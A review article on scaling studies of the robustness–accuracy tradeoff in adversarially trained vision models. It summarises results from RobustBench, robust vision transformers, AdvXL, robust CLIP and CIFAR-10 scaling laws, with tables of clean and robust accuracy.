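# Scaling studies of the robustness–accuracy tradeoff in vision models

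## The tradeoff, how it is measured, and why scale could matter

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier err. A person still sees the dog in an altered photograph, but an ordinary neural network may label it "frog" with near certainty. The most successful remedy so far is adversarial training, which trains the network on images perturbed in this way. This makes classifiers more robust, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than classifiers trained without it. Researchers call this the robustness–accuracy tradeoff. They first described it in networks that are small by present standards, and later studies varied model size and the amount of training data to find out whether the tradeoff persists.

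### Attacks, training and scores

Every result in this field depends on a perturbation budget, ε, which limits how much an attacker may change an image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common way of measuring the change, ε is the most that any pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, researchers usually allow 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, they usually allow 4/255. The attacker is therefore weaker on ImageNet but the classification task is harder, so robust accuracies on the two datasets can't be compared directly.

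Standard training looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss L (a measure of how wrong the answers are) as small as possible over images x with labels y. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe adversarial training as the same minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x′, y; θ) ]

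For each image, the inner part finds the worst permitted copy x′, and the outer part adjusts the weights to do better on that copy. Finding x′ exactly is infeasible for large networks, so most training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps. The search is rerun from the start at every weight update, which makes adversarial training much slower than standard training. Tsipras and colleagues reduced ImageNet to a few broad classes, such as "dog" and "fish", partly for that reason.

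A widely used variant lets the researcher choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2019) split the error under attack into the ordinary error on clean images and a "boundary error", which comes from correctly classified images close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to push them across. Their training loss, TRADES, is the clean loss plus a penalty, weighted by β, for changing the prediction under attack. When Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020) raised β from 1 to 6 on the cut-down ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 88.9% and robust accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.1%.

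Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget, and nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that running an attack gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Several published defences looked strong only because they were tested against weak attacks.

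The usual test is now AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks and uses the same settings for every model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and one, Square Attack, does not use the model's gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to submitted models, and its organisers exclude designs that mostly hinder attacks, such as networks with random components. AutoAttack can still overestimate robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design.

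### The penalty and the pictures

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of three datasets: CIFAR-10, the cut-down ImageNet and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST. The benefit faded as the training set grew. On the full datasets, the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than the standard ones, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget increased. This gap, the clean-accuracy penalty, is the clean accuracy of a comparable model with standard training minus that of the adversarially trained model, in percentage points.

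Tsipras and colleagues also found a benefit of robustness, which is that the network's gradients are easier for people to interpret. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can be viewed as an image showing what influences the network's answer. For standard networks this image looks like noise, while for robust ones it follows edges and outlines that a person would pick out. When they ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training (about eight times larger on CIFAR-10), it turned images into what looked like members of another class if the network was robust, but produced noisy versions of the originals if it was standard. Their evidence consisted of example images, and they called the gradient experiments exploratory.

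"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" uses a toy dataset to explain the accuracy penalty mathematically. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature carries almost no information, but the average of all d can predict the label well. With η = 3/√d, the mean of that average is three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses only the average exceeds 99% clean accuracy. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. That budget is too small to flip the strong feature.

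In this setting, clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ implies robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, for example, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, so a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy must follow the weak features in at least 80% of those cases. The attack creates the same conflict between features in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from natural ones, so it follows the strong feature in at most 20% of them, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that ignores the weak features has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

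This argument does not depend on the number of training examples. Even a classifier that knew the distribution perfectly would have to choose between accuracy and robustness, so if natural images are like the toy dataset, no amount of data or computing power will remove the penalty.

### Why scale is a test

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that natural images are like that. They argue that a perturbation too small for people to notice does not change what an image shows, so people are both accurate and robust classifiers, and the penalty must come from learning from limited data. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people disregard.

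Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate how correct extra examples can do harm by fitting a smooth curve to a few points on a staircase. The smoothest curve through these points alone is close to a straight line and stays near the staircase. Adversarial training in effect adds copies of each point, shifted slightly sideways but still correct. The curve then has to follow the flat step around each point, which makes it deviate widely from the staircase where points are sparse. This raises the overall error, but the increase shrinks as the sample grows.

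Raghunathan and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-10, where the penalty fell as they added labelled images. In the curves of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the penalty appeared as data grew. These results can both be correct, and Raghunathan and colleagues point to concurrent work by Min and others, who prove for a simple model that the penalty first grows and then disappears under weak attackers, but remains even with infinite data under attackers strong enough to change the true answer.

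Their most useful results come from a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a penalty of 7.9 points. They then used a standard model to label 500,000 more images and added these to the training data. Clean accuracy rose to 96.4% for the standard network and 91.8% for the robust one, cutting the penalty to 4.6 points, while robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. The new training method also added a loss on clean images to the adversarial loss, so the extra images may not account for all of the improvement.

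Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the minimum was 0.212, more than twice the attack size of 0.031. If classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that labels every image by its nearest class has perfect clean accuracy. It also has perfect robust accuracy against perturbations of size r, because they move an image at most r from its own class and leave it at least r from any other. This theorem does not apply to the toy dataset because its normal distributions overlap.

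This result is weaker than it may sound. The distances come from finite sets of images, and Yang and colleagues concede that these distances do not establish perfect accuracy for the whole population of images. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing where each class lies, which training has to discover. The theorem does not establish how many images that takes, but the paper's experiments suggest that CIFAR-10 has too few. An adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. These gaps mean that the network has overfitted, and the usual remedy is more data.

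Another explanation for the tradeoff, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to Nakkiran, is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but the network is too simple to express it. In that case, a larger network would help where more images would not. Under any of these explanations, the penalty should shrink with scale, though under the toy model it should level off somewhere above zero. If the penalty is still falling at the largest size that can be trained, we can't tell where it will stop.

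### Two ways to reckon the penalty

The size of the penalty depends heavily on which standard model counts as "comparable". The ImageNet list that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common mid-sized convolutional network, with 64.0% clean accuracy. The same architecture with standard training reaches 76.5%, so the penalty is 12.5 points. The best standard models, which also learn from huge collections of other images, reach about 91.0%, which raises the penalty to 27 points. The 27-point figure is closer to what a user gives up by choosing this robust model over the best classifier available. The 12.5-point figure is a better estimate of the effect of adversarial training itself, because the 27-point figure also includes differences in architecture and data.

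RobustBench's 98 robust entries on CIFAR-10 trail the best standard models by 12.0 points on average, and its 29 on ImageNet trail by 18.0. The mean gap is 29.5 points for the 38 entries on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in a hundred classes. The averages by year of publication are as follows, with 99.5% as the best standard result on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet throughout.

| Year | CIFAR-10 entries | Mean clean accuracy | Gap (points) | ImageNet entries | Mean clean accuracy | Gap (points) |
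|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 87.1% | 12.4 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 18 | 87.0% | 12.5 | 1 | 62.6% | 28.4 |
| 2020 | 25 | 84.6% | 14.9 | 4 | 60.3% | 30.7 |
| 2021 | 23 | 88.4% | 11.1 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 17 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 5 | 72.6% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 4 | 93.2% | 6.3 | 13 | 75.9% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 10 | 91.4% | 8.1 | 6 | 77.3% | 13.7 |

The gap has roughly halved on ImageNet and narrowed on CIFAR-10, but the averages are sensitive to which models are included. One five-layer network, designed to be provably robust, has 44.7% clean accuracy and lowers the 2020 CIFAR-10 average by 1.7 points. Four entries from 2019 and 2020 make the gap look smaller than it is because they have high clean accuracy but almost no robustness against AutoAttack. The apparent setback on CIFAR-10 in 2024 comes from three models trained without extra images. The other seven average 93.7%, though two of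 them get part of their accuracy from a standard network used alongside the robust one. The list also omits at least one strong model. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports an ImageNet result 11.4 points above the previous record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy.

Comparing models with the same architecture removes some of this noise. RobustBench lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 with 94.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. A robust version from 2019 is 5.1 points less accurate, and one from 2023, trained with 20 million synthetic images, is 2.3 points less accurate. But the standard network was trained without synthetic images, so the 2.3-point gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training. The very large network at the top of the leaderboard has no standard counterpart on the list. A smaller gap in a later year may come from bigger networks, more images, a better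 loss function or a change in who submitted models. Separating the effect of size from the others requires training a series of models with one recipe and changing one quantity at a time.

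## Robust vision transformers, from ImageNet to a billion images

In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained robust models of one network design in three sizes on ImageNet, with a standard version of each for comparison. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and relates the patches to one another through an operation called attention. Transformers lack convolutional networks' built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and must learn it from data. Researchers therefore usually train them with heavy augmentation, which means blending training images, pasting pieces of one into another, distorting them or blanking out parts.

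### Why the usual recipe fails under attack

Most of the experiments use XCiT, a transformer whose form of attention takes less compute. With standard training, its small version, XCiT-S12, reaches 82.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for a ResNet-50 of about the same size. But after adversarial training with the usual transformer recipe, XCiT-S12 reaches 28.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.51% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

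To find the cause, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on a hundred ImageNet classes, including one for every combination of four heavy augmentations. A very small XCiT trained with all four had 56.64% clean accuracy and 35.38% robust accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's attacks, compared with 66.78% and 39.22% when trained with none.

Their final recipe makes three changes. The perturbation budget ε grows gradually to its full size over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). Augmentation is limited to cropping, flipping and small colour changes. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update, is increased tenfold to 0.5. Adding these changes one after another gave the following results on the full ImageNet.

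| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + ε warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Robust accuracy rose by 13 points with no loss of clean accuracy, so a badly tuned robust model can improve a great deal before any tradeoff between the two appears.

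Debenedetti and colleagues trace the improvement to the attacks used in training. On ImageNet they could afford only one or two gradient steps per image, and a network that learns from feeble attacks will resist only feeble attacks. They measured how close a k-step attack comes to full strength by comparing its loss with that of a 200-step attack:

d_k = [ L(x + δ_k) − L(x + δ_200) ] / L(x + δ_200)

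Here δ_k is the perturbation found in k steps, and a value near zero means the short attack is almost as damaging as the long one. Throughout training, one-step attacks came closer to the strength of the long attack against XCiT-S12 trained with the new recipe than against the ResNet-50. They were much less effective against XCiT-S12 trained with the usual recipe plus warm-up than against either of those models.

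The evidence is a correlation across a handful of networks, but it extends beyond transformers, so attention is evidently not essential. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, collapsed during adversarial training with heavy augmentation but reached 44.44% robust accuracy with the light recipe, more than XCiT-S12. Short attacks against it were also effective.

A network can also score well because its gradients mislead the attacker, but that seems unlikely here. Of 5,000 test images, the network still classified 2,345 correctly after AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, and the other two attacks caused only one more error.

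### The penalty in three sizes

Debenedetti and colleagues then applied the recipe to two larger XCiTs. They also trained all three sizes with standard training for 100 epochs. The table gives the resulting penalties.

| Model | Parameters | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Penalty (points) | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 26M | 80.36% | 72.34% | 8.0 | 41.78% |
| XCiT-M12 | 46M | 81.71% | 74.04% | 7.7 | 45.24% |
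| XCiT-L12 | 104M | 82.65% | 73.76% | 8.9 | 47.60% |

Robust models lose about a tenth of the standard model's clean accuracy at every size, and a fourfold increase in parameters does not reduce this loss. The larger networks do gain almost six points of robustness.

XCiT-L12, the largest model, is not quite comparable with the other two. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained it with one-step attacks, as they did the others, but it reached only 43.78% robust accuracy, less than XCiT-M12, so they retrained it with two-step attacks. Stronger training attacks tend to lower clean accuracy. When Wang increased the attack from one step to two in the final stage of training a ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.2% and robust accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.3%. The extra step may therefore explain why XCiT-L12 has the highest penalty of the three.

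The choice of standard model affects the penalty more than the differences in size do. XCiT-S12 with standard training reaches only 78.96% under the light recipe, which would make its penalty 6.6 points, compared with 9.7 points when measured against the original XCiT's 82.0%. The figures in the table are at least typical, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found a mean gap of 8.5 points between 30 robust ImageNet models and standard models of the same architecture.

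On an easier task the penalty can be much smaller. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned XCiT-S12 on Caltech-101, photographs of 101 kinds of object, with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 87.59%, 2.8 points below the 90.36% from standard fine-tuning. A ResNet-50 lost 5.6 points. On Oxford Flowers, whose classes are flower species, the XCiT penalty was 8.8 points.

### AdvXL and the billion-image model

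All three XCiTs were trained on the same images. If the penalty comes from a shortage of data, as Raghunathan and colleagues argue, we should not expect a larger network alone to remove it. AdvXL, the training method in Wang's paper, increases both model size and the amount of data. The largest robust ImageNet models before it had about 200 million parameters, while AdvXL goes up to a billion parameters and more than a billion images.

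The main obstacle is that adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. AdvXL reduces this time by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses single-step attacks and images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, which have a quarter as many patches as the usual 224 × 224 images. The short second stage uses three-step attacks and full-size images.

Wang tested this on a ViT-B/16 (16 is the patch width in pixels). After the first stage alone, it had 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% robust accuracy under PGD-20. The second stage raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%. Training at full size throughout gave 75.5% and 54.5%, but the first stage then took four times as much computation. Using three-step attacks in the first stage as well did not improve robustness.

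Images from the web come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL handles these with part of CLIP, a system of two networks that turn images and texts into vectors, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar ones. Wang took a text network that had already been trained on clean data and froze it, so that only the image network changed. For a batch of n pairs, with vᵢ the vector of the perturbed image i and tᵢ the vector of its caption, the loss is

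L = −(1/2n) Σᵢ [ log( exp(tᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) ]

where τ is a learned scale. The loss is low when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images in the batch, and each image is closer to its own caption than to the others. The attacker perturbs the images to break these matches, and training restores them.

On ImageNet's labelled images, AdvXL uses the heavy augmentation that Debenedetti and colleagues advise against. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, suggest why this can work. They too failed to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights. But when they started from a network that had undergone standard training, heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% and also raised its clean accuracy. For a small ViT, it changed robust accuracy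 by only 0.1 points with 50 epochs of training, and the gain came when they extended training to 300 epochs. The robust ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also had 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. The light recipe may therefore suit small networks trained on short schedules from random weights. AdvXL also starts from random weights on ImageNet, but its networks are larger, its first stage lasts 200 epochs, and its early attacks are weak. Wang's ablations do not vary augmentation, so it is unclear which of these differences matters.

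### Model, data and schedule

Wang's scaling experiments vary the size of the network (ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, from small to large), the training set, and the number of images processed in the first stage, counting repeats. ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet. ImageNet-21K is a larger labelled collection of about 13 million images, and LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are sets of captioned images from the web. Each larger set supplements ImageNet-1K.

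| Network | Training set | Images processed | Compute (ViT-B = 1) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256M | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256M | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256M | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | + ImageNet-21K | 256M | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | + ImageNet-21K | 789M | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
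| ViT-H/14 | + ImageNet-21K | 789M | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | + LAION-400M | 2.56B | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | + DataComp-1B | 5.12B | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More varied training data improves accuracy even when the network processes the same number of images. Adding ImageNet-21K to ViT-L's training set raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4. Tripling the number of images processed then raised clean accuracy by another 1.4 points and robust accuracy by another 2.2.

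How much a larger network improves robustness depends on the training data. On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-L to ViT-H took three times the computation and raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K, the same change raised it by 2.2 points. Clean accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both cases (1.7 and 1.8 points), so the smaller dataset limited the gain in robustness specifically. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the first stage of training used two-step attacks for ViT-H and one-step attacks for ViT-L, and with ImageNet-21K, ViT-H was also trained on smaller images.

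The largest improvement is in the last row, where clean accuracy is 4.3 points higher and robust accuracy 7.7 points higher than for ViT-H on ImageNet-21K. The dataset and the number of images processed both changed, so their effects can't be separated. Wang found no sign of saturation.

After further training on larger images, the ViT-H/14 reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 69.8% under AutoAttack. A ViT-g/14 with a billion parameters reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with the same clean accuracy, using 1.6 times the computation. The best earlier model, a Swin-L, had 78.9% clean accuracy and 59.6% under AutoAttack. The ViT-g result still appears to be the highest on ImageNet at the end of 2026. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes AdvXL networks among its robust image encoders.

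### How large is AdvXL's penalty?

Wang did not train standard versions of these networks, so estimating the penalty requires baselines from other papers. *Bootstrap Masked Visual Modeling via Hard Patches Mining* (2023) lists 80.9% for a ViT-B and 82.6% for a ViT-L, both trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K alone in the standard way. AdvXL's versions are 7.9 and 7.8 points lower. The recipes differ in detail, but the result agrees with the XCiT series that a larger network does not reduce the penalty on a fixed dataset.

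For the ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B, the nearest standard model comes from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021). It reaches 86.9% on 224-pixel images and 87.8% on 448-pixel images, while AdvXL's final images were 336 pixels wide. This comparison gives a penalty of 3 to 4 points, which is probably too low because the standard model used only ImageNet-1K and its training began with reconstructing hidden parts of images. A standard ViT-H with a billion extra images would probably do better, but it is unlikely to beat the best standard model of any kind, at about 91.0%, so the penalty is probably at most 7.1 points.

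Even this upper limit is slightly below the 7.8 points estimated for ViT-L on ImageNet-1K. The penalty therefore seems to have shrunk as data grew, but the estimates are too rough to show by how much.

AdvXL's robust ViT-g is harder to compare with a standard network. *EVA-CLIP* (2023) reports 78.5% clean accuracy for a standard network of similar size, which is lower than the ViT-g's. But the ViT-g trained on ImageNet's labels and the EVA-CLIP network did not, so the comparison does not show that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy.

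### A robust CLIP

ΔCLIP allows a closer comparison. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained this version of CLIP adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B. CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the test's labels, by choosing the class name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. On ImageNet, ΔCLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under two strong gradient attacks, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's original CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude from results like these that robustness came "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance".

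The drop in clean accuracy looks so small partly because OpenAI's model is smaller (a ViT-L against ΔCLIP's ViT-H) and was trained on 400 million image–text pairs instead of more than a billion. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) reports 81.5% accuracy for a standard ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, and compared with that model the drop is 6.7 points instead of 1.8. This pair isn't perfectly matched either, because half of ΔCLIP's captions were synthetic and its last training stage used a perturbation budget of 8/255, which may have lowered its clean accuracy further.

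The gap between these two ViT-H models also varies widely across tests. It is 3.0 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, and 10.8 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers get them wrong, the standard model scores 76.9% and ΔCLIP 46.1%, a gap of almost 31 points, much larger than the small gap on ImageNet itself.

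### Scaling without adversarial training

Larger models and datasets might bring some robustness by themselves. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, nearly all without adversarial training. They altered ImageNet pictures with colour shifts, two kinds of geometric mask, pasted objects and corruptions such as noise and blur, and also tested artistic renditions. None of these attacks uses the model's gradients. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the change.

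Taken separately, ten times more data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times more parameters with one 13.4 points lower. Large models usually have large training sets, however, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

In this fit, ten times more data lowers the success rate by only half a point. Data was decisive in AdvXL, but the two studies measure different things. AdvXL changed the dataset within one training method, while the 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and the quality of their training images. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, slightly below that of models trained on about 155 times as many.

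Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet-50s on masked images. The networks remained robust to masks of new shapes but not to masks in new colours, so even training against one kind of change did not protect against a closely related one. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image–text pairs, had 0% zero-shot accuracy under such attacks on all fifteen datasets in the ΔCLIP comparison, which suggests that ordinary training does not help against them even at large scale.

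## Scaling laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10

AdvXL includes too few ImageNet runs to estimate how far its gains would continue. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so researchers can do hundreds of training runs and fit a scaling law to the results. This is a formula that predicts loss or accuracy from model size, data size and compute. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

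### A power law in compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the number of attack steps (1 to 10), the activation function and the length of training, and gave some of the networks a million generated images in addition to CIFAR-10's own. They then divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the best model in each and fitted

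AutoAttack accuracy (%) = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, so a model at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute. That figure is very uncertain because the exponent is rounded, and a value just under 0.015 would require only about 30,000 times the compute. Carbon emissions grow almost in proportion to compute, rising about ninefold for every tenfold increase.

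The fit is also fairly weak, with an R² of 0.76, and the runs span only two orders of magnitude of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues also could not reproduce another group's important earlier result of 63.58% for a WideResNet-70-16, reaching 59.92% with the same published settings. By their formula, closing that gap would take almost 400 times the compute, which is more than the whole range they explored. Some unidentified detail of the training procedure evidently has a large effect.

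The formula also describes training with at most a million generated images. Other groups had already reached 71% on the same test, some using up to 50 million images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that model size mattered more when the training set included generated images. Similarly, AdvXL's larger networks gained more robustness from larger datasets. The formula cannot represent this interaction between model size and data because its only input is compute.

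### Separating model size, data and image quality

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, treated model size, number of images and image quality as separate inputs to their scaling laws. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, using 10-step PGD and the TRADES loss with β = 5. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used 5 million to 100 million generated images per run and showed each image to the network once, with rare exceptions.

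They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which estimates how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The generators turn noise into a picture over several steps, and cutting the number of steps makes the pictures worse. In this way Bartoldson and colleagues obtained seven sets of images, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Their main formula is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

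where L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network reduces A/N^α, and more images reduce B′/D^β. E′ is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and an endless supply of images of the same quality. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and the two remaining quantities depend on FID:

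B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Poor images raise the floor, the loss at which the network stops improving. They also lower B′, so the network gains less from additional images. The floor is 0.74 at an FID of 14.26 and 0.56 at an FID of 1.65. It falls to 0.48 at an FID of zero, which would be equivalent to having unlimited real CIFAR-10 images.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated A, B, E, α and β from 40 runs on the best images, and the effect of FID from three other sets of images. The formula then accurately predicted losses on two sets not used in the fit, but it fitted poorly when they included the worst set.

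A training run takes about 7822ND operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6ND for language models. Adversarial training explains part of the difference. Ten attack steps take as much compute as 20 forward passes through the network, and the rest of the update takes another 7, for a total of 27, compared with 3 for an ordinary update. Convolution explains the remaining difference, because it applies each weight at many positions in the image and so takes about 290 operations per parameter in every forward pass.

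For a fixed compute budget, increasing N means decreasing D. Minimising L under this constraint gives an optimal model size that grows as FLOPs^0.48 and an optimal dataset size that grows as FLOPs^0.52. With ten times the compute, the optimal model has about 3.0 times the parameters and the optimal dataset has about 3.3 times the images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted their results in two other ways. The simpler method, the envelope fit, draws a power law with no floor through the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, separately for each image set. The more elaborate method keeps the floor but lets poor image quality cap the benefit of additional images, so it can fit all seven sets at once. All three methods indicated that the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16, was too large for its compute and had trained on too few images.

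### New models and their clean accuracy

To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large with the same compute, and then a much bigger one. The table compares both with the earlier record holder, whose figures come from *Auto-ART* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (earlier best) | 267M | 93.25% | 70.69% |
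| WideResNet-82-8, same compute | 79M | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16, largest run | 366M | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The smaller network did 0.9 points better, which supports the advice to train smaller models on more images. It also needs less compute to run. Another network, trained only on 300 million generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy.

The largest run, which processed 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct generated ones, allows a further check on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss L into robust accuracy with the linear fit accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L (R² = 0.98). For 366 million parameters, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.695, which the fit converts to an accuracy of 73.7%. The fit estimates accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack,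 so the network did slightly better than expected. One possible reason is that an eighth of its training images were real CIFAR-10 photographs.

From the earlier record to the largest run, robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points and clean accuracy by only 0.4. The clean-accuracy penalty relative to the best standard models, which reach 99.5%, fell from 6.3 to 5.8 points. Neither architecture has a published accuracy under standard training, so Bunzel substitutes that of a much smaller network, WideResNet-40-8 (95.34%). Against that baseline, the penalty fell from 2.1 to 1.7 points, but it would probably be larger against a standard network as large as the robust ones and trained on the same generated images.

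Clean accuracy had less room to improve. The number of errors fell by 6% on clean images and by 10% under attack, so the two gains are more even in relative terms than in percentage points. But Bartoldson and colleagues did not fit a separate scaling law for clean accuracy or train the same models without adversarial training, so their study cannot establish how the clean-accuracy penalty scales.

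### The plateau near 90%

Applying the published constants and the linear conversion to larger compute budgets gives the following robust accuracies, assuming each budget is split optimally between network and data.

| Compute (largest run = 1) | Images at FID 1.65 | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| 100 | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| 1 million | 81.7% | 87.5% |
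| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the loss above the floor, so each successive increase reduces the loss by less. At the present scale, perfect training images would help more than a hundredfold increase in compute. Even then, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is roughly human accuracy on the attacked images.

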